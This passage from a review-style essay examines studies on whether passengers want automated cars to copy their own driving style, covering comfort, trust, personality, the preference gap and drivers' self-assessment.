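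They found the defensive human by far the most comfortable. The odds of a high comfort rating during the ride were about seven times as high for the defensive human as for the neural network, and four times as high as for the aggressive human. The aggressive human was rated only slightly better than the network during the ride, and no better on the overall comfort rating at the end.

The paper presents this as a preference for human-like driving, but the network was a poor example of an automated driver. It had learned to imitate only ten people, the researchers had hand-tuned the controls that carried out its plans, and its speed sometimes changed suddenly. A better reading is that people preferred the human because that was the only smooth driver of the three.

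The naturalness ratings are more useful here, because Peng and colleagues told participants that a natural style was the one "closest to your own driving". They also measured sensation seeking, a liking for risk and intense experiences. The 11 people who scored higher on it found the aggressive and defensive drives about equally natural, but found the defensive one more comfortable. They seem to have recognised some of their own driving in the aggressive style without wanting to be driven that way. But this compares the style they preferred only with how they think they drive.

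Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018), in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, drew a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. They had 29 people use two automated systems on a simulated motorway. One changed lanes by itself when the driver used the indicator, while the other made the driver take over the steering for every overtaking manoeuvre. Sixty per cent preferred the system that changed lanes itself and 37% the other. The automated lane changes followed quite a different path from the drivers' own, so Madigan and colleagues suggest that matching a driver's style may matter less than people had assumed.

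But the participants were choosing between a car that did the work of changing lanes and one that handed it back to them 12 times per drive, so they may have put up with an unfamiliar path to avoid the effort. The split was also close. If neither system were more popular, a group of this size would still split like this by chance about a quarter of the time. Abe, Sato and Itoh (2015), whom Madigan and colleagues cite, made a more direct comparison of cars passing bicycles and scooters. Their participants trusted a car more when it steered out earlier and left more room, even when they didn't drive like that themselves.

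### When a matching style did well

The strongest evidence for matching comes from overtaking experiments by Griesche and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center. They had more than 40 people drive on a two-lane motorway in a moving simulator. The participants had to keep to 120 km/h, which forced them to overtake slower vehicles. In one situation the left lane was free, and in the other two a car was approaching in it at 140 or 160 km/h.

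Käthner and Griesche report that a computer program found each person's representative manoeuvre and sorted the drivers into four groups with similar speeds, positions and sideways accelerations. The researchers took one typical style from each group. Some months later, 35 of the participants came back and supervised a car with level 2 automation as it drove in the four typical styles and in their own.

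They rode through three overtaking manoeuvres at a time, each lasting about 40 seconds, and named the best and the worst. Each style came up six times per situation, as it would if the researchers showed every possible set of three out of the five styles. To score a style, the researchers subtracted the number of times a participant called it worst from the number of times they called it best, and divided the difference by six. Scores could range from −1 (always worst) to 1 (always best).

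On average, people gave their own style a positive score in all three situations, and most preferred a style that was the same as their own or similar. But with only four groups, this standard is easy to meet. If the groups were equally large, ordered from gentle to aggressive, and counted as similar when adjacent, a person choosing a group at random would pick their own or a similar one 62.5% of the time. The slides don't define similarity precisely enough to show how far the result exceeded chance.

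The same experiments also suggested that passengers prefer gentler driving. In each situation, participants rated one style significantly worse than the others, and these styles had stronger sideways acceleration and smaller safety distances. People who drove like that themselves wanted more room and gentler movements as passengers. A few others preferred a style quite unlike their own for reasons the researchers couldn't predict. So most people may have liked driving close to their own because most already drove moderately.

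Käthner and Griesche also tested how much a car would gain by adapting to its driver. They compared the typical style that was most popular overall with the style that a formula predicted each person would like, based on how that person drove:

| Situation | Most popular style for everyone | Style predicted for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane free | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Car approaching at 140 km/h | 0.23 | 0.40 |
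| Car approaching at 160 km/h | 0.23 | 0.48 |

In the last improvement, the predicted style gained about one and a half extra net "best" choices out of six. The researchers describe this as a 110% improvement, but percentages are misleading for a score that can be zero or negative. The gain is substantial, although it would be exaggerated if the researchers fitted the formula to the same 35 people they tested it on. The formula used people's driving to predict their preferences, not to copy their style, so it could give an aggressive driver a gentle car.

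Sun and colleagues (2020) also found support for matching. In a fixed simulator with a complete car cabin, 36 people in China trusted a personalised automated car more than a standard one and found it more comfortable. However, Haselberger and colleagues cite an experiment by Scherer and colleagues (2016) as evidence against matching. That experiment, with 20 people in Germany, compared replays of people's own driving with rides that followed preset patterns of acceleration.

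Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018) had 20 younger and 20 older people drive in a simulator and then ride in four automated drives, some more familiar than others. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, the younger group (aged 25 to 35) preferred replays of their own driving, while the older group (65 to 84) preferred a faster, more aggressive style than their own, recorded from the younger drivers.

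Age doesn't explain the disagreements between studies, however. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style*, review another experiment in which younger drivers wanted a defensive car and disliked their own style most. In a different experiment, older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one. They might well like a brisk, competent ride even more, but a study can only show this if it includes such a ride.

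### Comparisons on a real motorway and with adjustable cars

It's practically impossible to replay someone's drive on a public road, because the other traffic will be different. The closest researchers can get is to record how people drive, take them along the same road in an automated car, and check whether those who drive like the car enjoy the ride more.

Vasile and colleagues did this on a 71-kilometre motorway route near Stuttgart. They analysed data from 42 people, all Mercedes-Benz employees who didn't work on driver assistance. Participants drove the first half of the route normally, without knowing that the car was recording them. The researchers then asked them to drive back the way they would want a level 3 car to drive. Finally, participants rode the whole route in the passenger seat of a car that appeared to be driving itself but was using ordinary level 2 assistance, with a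 safety driver who stepped in when necessary.

The researchers scored each drive from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using top speed, time gaps and the time spent above the speed limit. The automated car scored 0.18 on average. Of the participants, 23 drove similarly to the car and the other 19 drove more aggressively. On a scale from −3 to +3, the similar drivers rated their comfort during the ride at 2.26 on average, compared with 1.83 for the others. The two groups felt equally safe.

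People may prefer a car that matches them, but the result could also mean that faster drivers are more critical of any automated car. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations, because all 23 people with a matching car were fairly defensive drivers and nobody rode in a car that was more aggressive than they were. The statistical test also treated more than 2,500 individual ratings as independent. The less well matched group's rating of 1.83 was still well on the comfortable side.

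The drive back comes close to measuring the preference gap on a real road. The participants' normal driving scored 0.38 on average, and the driving they wanted from an automated car scored 0.36, which wasn't a significant difference. Either the participants had no average preference gap, or they couldn't demonstrate one from the driver's seat, where they still controlled the car and could anticipate its movements.

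Their later answers suggest that the demonstrations were incomplete. When asked which style they would want in a level 3 car, 26 of the 42 chose the automated car's style, alone or with others. Only 23 people drove like that car, so at least three of the more aggressive drivers chose a gentler style than their own. But participants could tick several answers, and they had just had a pleasant trip in the car.

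Another method is to let people adjust the car themselves. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, recorded 14 people driving on a motorway in a moving simulator, then gave them a touchscreen to change how the automated car followed, overtook and cornered. With the settings people chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had themselves, stayed closer to the centre of the lane and left longer gaps. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't want a car to imitate them.

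The longer gaps are good evidence for this, because participants could set the distance themselves. The smoothness and lane position are less convincing, because the screen had no setting for wobble and a computer usually steers more steadily than a person whatever the settings. Even a participant who wanted an exact copy of their own driving would have ended up with a smoother, better-centred car.

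Shah and colleagues also report that people's chosen styles were often the inverse of their own driving. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is positive when two sets of measurements differ from the average in the same direction and negative when they differ in opposite directions. But the result depends on which average they used. Suppose three people drive at 110, 120 and 130 km/h, and each wants the car to go 30 km/h slower than they drive. The average of all six speeds is 105, so all three drive faster than average but want a car that goes slower than average, which makes their similarity negative. Yet the fastest driver wants the fastest car. If the researchers combined manual and automated drives in this way, a negative value shows only that people wanted a gentler style than their own, not that the most aggressive drivers wanted the gentlest cars.

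### Why the results differ

| Study | People | What "own style" meant | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griesche and colleagues | 35 | A representative overtaking manoeuvre out of 25 | Four typical styles of other drivers | Most liked their own style or a similar one |
| Scherer and colleagues | 20 | Replay | Preset acceleration patterns | Own style not preferred |
| Basu and colleagues | 15 | Replay of one drive | A stranger's drive, one aggressive and one defensive drive | More defensive on average |
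| Hartwich and colleagues | 40 | Replay | Other people's drives | Younger people liked their own, older people a faster one |
| Sun and colleagues | 36 | A personalised car | A standard automated car | Personalised car preferred |
| Peng and colleagues | 24 | Participants' impression of what was closest to their driving | Two strangers' drives and a neural network | Defensive stranger most comfortable |
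| Vasile and colleagues | 42 | Recorded motorway driving, not replayed | One defensive car | More comfortable for those who drove like it |
| Haselberger and colleagues | 32 | Replay of the steering from one drive | Passive, lane-centred and sportive designs | Passive design preferred |
| Shah and colleagues | 14 | Recorded driving, not replayed | Adjustable automated car | Slower, with longer gaps |

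People's own driving tended to do well against other people's driving, as in the experiments by Griesche and colleagues and among the younger group in Hartwich and colleagues' study, but worse against rides designed by engineers. There are too few studies to be sure of this pattern, and they differ in the roads, manoeuvres and people they tested. But we would expect it if passengers care about both style and smoothness, since all recorded human driving has some wobble and a designed ride has almost none.

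A made-up example shows how one person could produce both results. Suppose a woman's usual driving is at 0 on a scale where higher numbers are more defensive, and that as a passenger she would like a ride at 0.3. She dislikes a ride more the further it is from 0.3, and the wobble in any recording of a human costs another 0.4 points:

| Ride | Distance from what she wants | Cost of wobble | Total dislike |
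|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of her own drive (0) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Gentle stranger's drive (1) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Aggressive stranger's drive (−1) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Gentle designed ride (0.5) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If researchers offer the passenger only the three human drives, she picks her own, and they conclude that people want a car that drives like them. They would conclude the opposite if they included the designed ride, because she would pick that instead.

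She could prefer the designed ride even if she had no preference gap. Suppose she wants exactly her usual style, at 0, but her recording is from her first attempt in an unfamiliar simulator and has a penalty of 0.6 for its wobble. She would then prefer the designed ride, because its penalty is only 0.5. Haselberger and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against replaying a single drive than against matching a person's habits. Käthner and Griesche's method of choosing a representative manoeuvre reduces this problem, which may partly explain why people's own style did better in their experiment.

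The studies also copied different parts of people's driving. A replay of someone's steering leaves out the speeds and distances that Shah and colleagues' participants wanted to change, and an overtaking manoeuvre at a fixed 120 km/h involves few of the choices people make on an ordinary trip. Someone may be happy with their own lane changes but still want the car to leave more room than they do.

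Researchers could test whether people want a copy of their own driving by comparing it with a gentler and a more aggressive version, but they would first have to average several of each person's drives to remove the wobble. None of the studies in the table did this.

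## Who wants a matching car, and who wants a gentler one?

Two surveys have found that people who trust automated cars tend to want one that drives about as they do, while people who distrust them tend to want a gentler one. This is the clearest pattern so far in who has a preference gap, although trust accounts for only a small part of the differences between people. Researchers have also tried to predict the gap from personality and from how aggressively people drive. Some conclude that aggressive drivers want an aggressive car, and others that they want a gentle one.

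### Trust in the car

Delmas and colleagues gave 103 French-speaking drivers written scenarios in which a level 3 car drove on a highway, a secondary road or a downtown street, in clear weather or heavy rain, with few or many vehicles around. For each of the 12 combinations, the drivers gave the speed they would want from the car and the speed they would drive themselves. The researchers told them that neither they nor the car would be penalized for speeding.

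In all 12 conditions, people wanted the car to go slower than they would drive, and the difference was statistically significant every time. These are the averages across light and heavy traffic, in km/h:

| | Speed they would drive | Speed they wanted from the car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear | 128.45 | 125.22 | −3.23 |
| Highway, rain | 107.22 | 103.54 | −3.68 |
| Secondary road, clear | 82.69 | 80.09 | −2.60 |
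| Secondary road, rain | 75.32 | 72.35 | −2.97 |
| Downtown, clear | 48.72 | 45.71 | −3.01 |
| Downtown, rain | 43.69 | 40.71 | −2.98 |

(A few entries in the paper's summary tables repeat one another by mistake, but the breakdown by road and weather doesn't have this problem.)

The difference between the speed people wanted from the car and the speed they would drive themselves is close to 3 km/h on every road, which is 2.5% of their driving speed on a clear highway and 6% downtown. Rain had a much larger effect. On the highway, it reduced the speed people wanted from the car by 22 km/h and the speed they would drive by 21 km/h, so they wanted the car to slow down for rain about as much as they would.

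Delmas and colleagues had expected the two speeds to be practically the same, but their test could not rule out a difference of 2.97 km/h or more. They chose this threshold because it was the smallest difference that a group of this size could reliably test, so it doesn't show whether a passenger would notice 3 km/h.

Preferences also varied widely around the averages. On a clear highway with few vehicles, the published statistics imply that people wanted the car to go an average of 2.6 km/h slower than they would drive, with a standard deviation of 10.3 km/h. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 40% of people would have wanted the car to go faster than they would drive. The true share may well be lower, since many people probably gave the same speed for the car as for themselves, but a car that drove 3 km/h below each person's own speed would still have been wrong for many of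 them.

At the end, participants rated their trust in automated cars from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The line that best fits the answers is:

difference in speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

Someone with a trust score of 1 would want the car to go 7.8 km/h slower than they would drive (−9.83 + 2.01 = −7.82). The difference shrinks to −3.8 km/h at a score of 3 and +0.2 km/h at a score of 5. Delmas and colleagues had also predicted that the most trusting people would want the car to go faster than they drive, but the estimated difference only reaches about zero.

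Trust explained only about 15% of the variation. Based on the published statistics, the standard deviation of people's average differences was about 5.8 km/h, and knowing their trust would reduce the uncertainty to about 5.3 km/h. A carmaker that asked its customers only about trust would match their preferred speeds only slightly better than one that subtracted 3 km/h for everyone. The measure of trust was also crude, because it was a single question. People answered it after the scenarios, so someone who had repeatedly asked for a slow car might have decided that they didn't trust it much.

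Knowing how fast a person would drive helps a little in predicting how fast they want the car to drive. On a clear highway, the speeds people wanted from the car varied more than the speeds they would drive themselves, with standard deviations of about 12 and 7 km/h. A car that used the same speed for everyone would typically miss a person's preferred speed by about 12 km/h. Driving 3 km/h slower than each person said they would drive would reduce that error to about 10 km/h.

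Both speeds are self-reported. On average, participants said they would drive at 128, 83 and 49 km/h on the three kinds of road in clear weather. The usual limits in France are 130, 80 and 50, so some participants may have given the speed they thought they ought to drive. If they actually drive faster than they said, but answered sincerely about the car, the true preference gap is larger than 3 km/h.

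For *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian (2021) asked 352 people 46 questions about how they drive and how a self-driving car should drive, covering speed, following distance, lane changes, acceleration and overtaking. Most people wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021). But among people who trusted or somewhat trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars, the scores for themselves and for the car weren't significantly different. This agrees well with the line that Delmas and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that these people wanted an exact match, since a small difference is hard to detect in part of a sample.

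Trust doesn't seem to make people want an aggressive car, however. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, Chen, Huang and Zhang (2023) measured how much 204 drivers in China trusted automated cars in general, then showed them videos of a careful and an aggressive car in six situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a flashing green light. Drivers with high initial trust gave both cars higher trust ratings than other drivers did. But careful drivers rated the aggressive car about 2 points out of 7 lower than the careful one, whether their initial trust was high, medium or low. Perhaps trust removes a reason to want extra caution but doesn't give people a reason to want more speed than they are used to.

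### A copy with adjustable aggression

Surveys can't show how people would react to a ride slightly gentler than their own driving, and the replay experiments couldn't show it well because they compared an imperfect recording of the person's driving with rides that differed from it in many ways. *MAVERIC*, by Schrum and colleagues, came closer to a fair test by using a system that learns to copy a person's driving style and can then make the copy more cautious or more aggressive.

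They first had 30 people drive for ten minutes each in a moving simulator, on a highway with two lanes in each direction, light traffic and a speed limit of 55 mph (89 km/h). Some of the vehicles ahead were always slower than the participant's target speed, so participants had to decide whether to overtake. Four of the 30 were professional drivers who also demonstrated an aggressive and a cautious style, which brought the total to 38 recordings.

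The researchers then trained a neural network to predict each person's speed, following distance and lane changes from the surrounding traffic and three numbers that represented the driver. Training adjusted these numbers, which had no preset meaning, together with the rest of the network to make the predictions as accurate as possible. As a result, people who drove alike ended up with similar numbers.

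The network also had to use the same three numbers to predict how aggressive the driver had claimed to be in a questionnaire scored from 11 to 55. This makes the style adjustable. Suppose, with invented weights, that the predicted score is 3 times the first number plus 4 times the second, and doesn't depend on the third. The smallest change that raises the score by 15 points adds 1.8 to the first number and 2.4 to the second (3 × 1.8 + 4 × 2.4 = 15). The third number and the habits it represents stay the same.

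In the second study, 24 new people drove on the same kind of highway. Schrum and colleagues kept the network unchanged and estimated only the three numbers for each person. Everyone then rode in four automated versions: a copy of their own driving, one shifted 15 points towards caution, one shifted 15 points towards aggression, and one that was as aggressive as the copy but differed in other ways. The network controlled only the speed, the following distance and the timing of lane changes. Conventional control software did the steering, so even the copy lacked the wobble of recorded human steering.

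The copies matched people's speed with 94% accuracy and their time headway with 80%. The shifted versions also worked as intended. The aggressive one drove faster, changed lanes more often and pulled back in closer to the vehicles it had overtaken, and people noticed the difference.

Even with the wobble gone, more than 20% of the participants preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. The shares depended on the question. Nine of the 24 found the aggressive version more comfortable than the copy, and 15 considered the cautious version equally or more competent.

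The steps weren't always equal, because Schrum and colleagues kept the shifted scores within the questionnaire's scale. A driver with a score of 20 could get the full 15 points of extra aggression but only 9 points of extra caution. The cautious version also didn't keep a longer minimum distance from the vehicle ahead, because on this open road that distance had little to do with how aggressive people said they were. A passenger who mainly wanted more room wouldn't have got it from any shift along this scale.

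### Personality

Schrum and colleagues also looked for traits that could explain who liked which version. The clearest result was that more conscientious people, those who tend to be responsible and dependable, favoured the cautious version over the copy. The correlations were .71 for perceived competence, .62 for trust, .50 for perceived intelligence and .46 for comfort. People who were more open to new experiences were more comfortable with the aggressive version, relative to the copy.

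The researchers call this analysis exploratory and make no claim about causes. Five personality traits, four ratings and two shifted versions to compare with the copy give 40 possible correlations, and about two would be statistically significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below .05/40 = .00125. The links between conscientiousness and preferring the cautious version for its competence (p < .001) and trustworthiness (p = .0011) would meet that threshold, but the link with openness (p = .015) would not. With only 24 people, though, a correlation of .71 is compatible with a true value from about .4 to .9.

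A larger experiment found that people's preferences didn't depend on the personality traits measured, and depended only marginally on how they described their own driving. Bellem, Thiel and colleagues (2018), in *Comfort in automated driving*, had 72 people in a simulator experience three versions each of a lane change, an acceleration and a braking manoeuvre. The versions differed in how strongly the car accelerated and how suddenly the acceleration changed. Most people liked gentle movements. When the car had to brake, their least favourite version was the one that imitated a human driver.

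These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Bellem and colleagues varied the feel of a manoeuvre lasting a few seconds, whereas Schrum and colleagues varied how fast the car went and how often it overtook during a whole drive. A conscientious person might object to a car that speeds but have no unusual preference about how it brakes. Personality may also affect how much people care about driving style. Bellem's doctoral thesis, *Comfort in Automated Driving* (2017), found that some personality types were less particular about the car's style, even though they liked the same style as everyone else.

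A University of Michigan study tested whether people want a car with a personality like their own. According to the World Economic Forum's *People want self-driving cars to share their personality* (2019), the researchers measured five personality traits in more than 440 drivers and then showed them videos filmed from the front seat of a car. The car drove differently in each video, for example by going fast on a snowy road. Despite that article's title, most people preferred the same kind of car, according to Michigan Public's *Driverless cars can't just be safe, they also need to be nice* (2019). Cars that seemed considerate, self-controlled and emotionally stable consistently got the best ratings. This looks more like a general liking for careful driving than a wish for a car like themselves.

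### Do aggressive drivers want an aggressive car?

For *The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles* (2016), Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues took assertive and defensive drivers on real roads in a car that seemed to drive itself. The car drove in a defensive style, an assertive style and a style modelled on light rail. People preferred the defensive style, and the researchers concluded that assertive drivers may not want an automated car to drive the way they do. Schrum and colleagues describe the result more strongly, writing that aggressive drivers preferred the defensive style even more than other people did.

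Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used a questionnaire to pick 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, leaving out everyone in between. In a desktop simulator with a wheel and pedals, half of each group rode in an aggressive automated car and half in a defensive one, so each combination had only eight people. The simulated city had a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). The defensive car drove at the limit, while the aggressive car drove at 52 mph and braked about twice as hard for intersections.

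Participants could press a button at any time to take control, although the car could handle every situation by itself. Taking over a working system like this is called an *intervention*. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers better, and the average number of interventions per person:

| | Aggressive drivers in aggressive car | Aggressive drivers in defensive car | Defensive drivers in aggressive car | Defensive drivers in defensive car |
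|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 6.13 |
| Comfort (0 to 8) | 6.50 | 5.75 | 4.00 | 6.63 |
| Preference (0 to 8) | 6.38 | 5.50 | 4.13 | 6.00 |
| Safety (0 to 8) | 5.88 | 5.88 | 3.88 | 7.00 |
| Interventions | 2.00 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Both groups gave a matching car higher ratings for trust, comfort and preference, and Ma and Zhang conclude that cars should drive like their users. But most of the effect came from the defensive drivers, who felt much less comfortable and less safe in the aggressive car. Aggressive drivers rated the aggressive car only 0.75 points higher for comfort, which is less than the uncertainty in that difference, and felt equally safe in both. They seemed not to mind much which car they got, though each group had only eight people.

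Their interventions are weak evidence too. The eight aggressive drivers in the defensive car took control 22 times, but one of them made at least nine of those interventions, all on straight roads. Each person rode in only one car, so nobody compared the two styles.

Chen and colleagues let everyone see both cars, which helps to explain the disagreement. They sorted their participants into aggressive and careful drivers based on a questionnaire about traffic violations. For people with high initial trust in automation, their statistical model gives these trust scores out of 7:

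| | Careful car | Aggressive car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers | 6.04 | 4.00 | −2.04 |
| Aggressive drivers | 5.95 | 4.63 | −1.32 |

Aggressive drivers trusted the aggressive car more than careful drivers did, as in Ma and Zhang's experiment. But aggressive drivers still trusted the careful car more than the aggressive one, which fits what Yusof and colleagues found.

So the claim that aggressive drivers want a more aggressive car has two meanings: more aggressive than other people want, or more aggressive than their own driving. It can be true in one sense and false in the other. Suppose everyone's preferred motorway speed follows this made-up rule:

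preferred speed = 55 + 0.5 × own speed

| Own speed | Preferred speed | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|
| 110 km/h | 110 km/h | 0 |
| 130 km/h | 120 km/h | −10 km/h |
| 150 km/h | 130 km/h | −20 km/h |

The fastest drivers want an automated car to drive faster than other drivers want it to, but they also want the largest reduction from their own speed. Researchers would therefore conclude that aggressive drivers want an aggressive car if they compared drivers with each other, but a gentler one if they compared each driver's preference with that person's own driving.

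Several findings fit a rule like this. In Craig and Nojoumian's survey, men described their own driving as more aggressive than women described theirs, and wanted a slightly more aggressive car than women did, though most people still wanted a car that drove more gently than they did. In the German overtaking experiments, the drivers who cornered hardest and left the least room wanted more room as passengers. Shah and colleagues found less support for the idea that defensive drivers want a car that drives as they do. They divided 14 participants into conservative, standard and aggressive drivers, and all three groups tended to choose a slower car with longer gaps, but each group was tiny.

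The main exception is MAVERIC, where people who described themselves as fast drivers thought the aggressive version was more intelligent, competent and trustworthy than the copy (correlations of .58, .44 and .43). They seem to have wanted a car that drove more aggressively than they did, which no other experiment here found for aggressive drivers. This could be due to chance, because even the strongest correlation (p = .0031) would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of correlations tested.

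The copy may also have been too cautious for them. It was based on ten minutes in a simulator, with researchers watching. Someone who usually drives fast but drove carefully that day would have got a careful copy, and the aggressive version might have been closer to their normal driving. Finally, the highway had light traffic, and the aggressive version mainly went faster and overtook more, without following more closely. People who like to travel quickly may want that from a car and still dislike being close to the vehicle in front.

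### A statistical trap

Anyone who predicts the preference gap from recorded driving style will tend to find that aggressive drivers want gentler cars, even if they don't, because recorded style is also used to calculate the gap. If a recording makes someone look more aggressive than they usually are, their preferred style will look gentler by comparison.

Suppose two people usually drive at 120 km/h and want a car that does the same. On the day of the experiment, one drives at 130 and the other at 110. Their preference gaps are −10 and +10 km/h, so the first driver appears to want a slower car and the second a faster one, even though both want their usual speed.

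Researchers can avoid this by recording at least two drives, using one to decide who counts as aggressive and the other to calculate the gap. The random variation in the two drives is then mostly unrelated. Questionnaires about driving habits also help, because they don't depend on how a person happened to drive that day, but they measure how people think they drive. Studies that use questionnaires also group drivers differently. Ma and Zhang used fixed cut-offs and classified about a third of the people they screened as aggressive, whereas Chen and colleagues used an algorithm to divide all 204 drivers into two groups and classified 133 as aggressive. Many of those 133 would probably have been in the middle group that Ma and Zhang excluded.

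### Driving habits and attitudes to automation

How people drive seems to matter even less for whether they accept automation at all. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, asked 206 drivers about their driving mistakes and risk-taking, then described two incidents in an automated car. In one, another vehicle merged dangerously on a highway. In the other, the car suddenly slowed down on an empty suburban street because of a hidden school. At each stage, participants chose what they would do, from leaving everything to the car to taking control.

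In a preliminary analysis, people's driving habits weren't significantly correlated with their attitudes to automated cars (−.08), how much control they left to the car (−.01) or how much they trusted it (.12). But people with negative attitudes to automated cars trusted the car in the scenarios much less (−.58). The study doesn't show whether driving habits predict the preferred style, because participants saw only pictures and text and had no styles to choose between. The results do suggest that trust and driving style are largely unrelated, so a carmaker couldn't infer one from the other.

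Trust probably depends on other things too. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people who were anxious about driving trusted automated cars less, and how much less depended on their confidence in their own ability. If distrust makes people want a slower car, some anxious drivers may want one that drives more cautiously than they do, even if they already drive defensively.

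### Does the preference last?

People might want a gentle ride only because automated cars are new to them. If so, they should come to prefer a style closer to their own as they get used to being driven, and a car could start out cautious and gradually drive more like its owner.

Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, tested 28 people aged 20 to 72 in a fixed simulator twice, a year apart. While the car drove itself, participants squeezed a lever whenever they felt uncomfortable, and squeezed harder the greater their discomfort. An eight-kilometre city drive was the same both times and included roadworks, red lights and a car cutting in. On another drive, the car approached a slower truck from behind three times, getting as close as 9.2 metres in the first year and 2.7 metres in the second.

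People who were uncomfortable the first time were usually uncomfortable again. The correlation between the two years was .71 for the city drive and .82 for the truck, even though the second approach to the truck was much closer and felt worse on average. Some of this stability may come from how people used the lever rather than how they felt. Of the seven people who never touched it on the first city drive, four didn't touch it on the second either.

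Initial trust was again the best predictor. More trusting people reported less discomfort, with correlations between −.24 and −.53 across the four drives. People who described their own driving as more offensive, meaning faster, sportier and riskier, also tended to report less discomfort, but these correlations were weaker (−.03 to −.28) and never significant. Older people in this group were more trusting (a correlation of .54), so it's hard to say how much of the effect is due to trust alone.

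However, the participants didn't use an automated car regularly in the year between their two visits, and Beggiato and colleagues think that regular use could well make people more comfortable. Their experiment also measured discomfort with only one fixed driving style, so it can't show whether anyone's preferred style changed. To find out, researchers could lend people a car with adjustable settings for several months, record how they drive it themselves, and see whether the settings they choose for automated driving move closer to their own style.

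## Do people know how they drive?

Larger studies have also found, as Basu and colleagues' experiment did, that people have only a rough idea of how they drive. But the claim that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive is true only if those beliefs also shape what they enjoy as passengers, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

### Most drivers think they are better than average

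Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked 80 people in Sweden and 81 in the United States to compare their safety or skill with that of the others in the experiment. Among the Swedes, 77% considered themselves safer than average and 69% more skilled. The American figures were 88% and 93%.

In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On a scale like Svenson's, 93% ranked themselves in the safer half and 91% in the more skilled half. Part of this result came from the scale, which had no option for being exactly average. When the researchers added one, the skill figure fell to 78%, but the safety figure fell only to 91%.

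Both experiments asked people for their rank, and only half of all drivers can be in the top half. This answers the objection that most drivers really can be better than average. They can be if average means the mean. If nine drivers never crash and a tenth crashes ten times, nine out of ten have fewer crashes than the average of one. It is harder to answer the objection that people disagree about what good driving is. Someone who leaves long gaps may value patience, while someone who drives fast may value quick reactions. Both could rank themselves near the top without being wrong about how they drive.

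People can think highly of their driving without thinking it is gentle. *Drivers' assessment of their own driving ability*, a Swedish postal survey of about 1,300 people who had held a licence for up to two years, found that those who considered themselves more skilful had a less defensive style. A car that matched their flattering self-image might drive briskly. Basu and colleagues' students don't seem to have thought of themselves as especially gentle either, since they placed themselves near the middle of the scale from conservative to adventurous.

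Neither Svenson nor Koppel and colleagues recorded anyone's driving. In *The Correlation Between Self-Assessment and Observation in Driving Style Classification*, Kamaludin, Karjanto and colleagues (2025) had an experienced observer ride with 41 young drivers in Malaysia. Afterwards, 29 of the drivers rated their own driving higher than the observer had. But the difference was statistically significant on only three of the 18 items, those on signalling, giving way and traffic lights. Most of these drivers seem to have overrated themselves slightly, though this is based on one observer's judgment.

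### How well do questionnaires predict recorded driving?

*The relationship between the Driver Behavior Questionnaire, Sensation Seeking Scale* (De Winter, Dreger and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison of drivers' questionnaire answers about their mistakes and violations with recordings of their driving. It covers about 2,700 American drivers, who took part for an average of 1.3 years. People who admitted more violations made more hard turns, with correlations of .21 for left turns and .24 for right turns. The correlations with hard starts (.07) and hard stops (.04) were close to zero.

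A correlation of .24 is little help in predicting how one person drives. If you picked two of these drivers at random, the one who admitted more violations would also make more hard right turns about 58% of the time. For hard stops, the figure would be about 51%, barely better than chance.

Direct questions about speed don't work much better. Thomas, Welsh and Morris (2024) studied 96 drivers over 1.46 million kilometres and found that the drivers' answers about their speed seldom matched the recordings. Drivers who gave different answers often drove at much the same speed.

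Driving-style questionnaires give some information about how people drive. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, had 62 people in Germany fill in the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory and drive a real car on rural roads. They compared six style scores with 180 measures of driving, which gave 1,080 correlations. They report 31 with a p-value below .01, when chance alone would produce about 11. In the strongest correlation (.47), people who described themselves as riskier drivers tended to vary their acceleration and braking more. Very few of the 31 concerned how people took bends or where they drove in the lane, so the questionnaire would be a poor guide to how a car should steer.

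Other researchers have also found that the questionnaire works for some styles and not others. *Is safety in the eye of the beholder?* (Useche, Faus and Alonso, 2022) describes a Dutch simulator experiment with 88 people, in which scores for careful, risky and angry driving were related to how people drove, but scores for anxious and distracted driving were not. *The value of self-report measures as indicators of driving behaviors* compared questionnaire answers with data from recorders in the cars of 151 young drivers, and those who described themselves as risky or hostile drove more riskily.

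People may be more accurate when they describe a single drive. In *Estimation of the Driving Style Based on the Users’ Activity*, participants rated their driving just after finishing, and their ratings correlated at .51 with motion-sensor data. This is higher than any of the correlations above, although the paper treats it as a failure. Remembering one recent drive is presumably easier than summing up years of habits.

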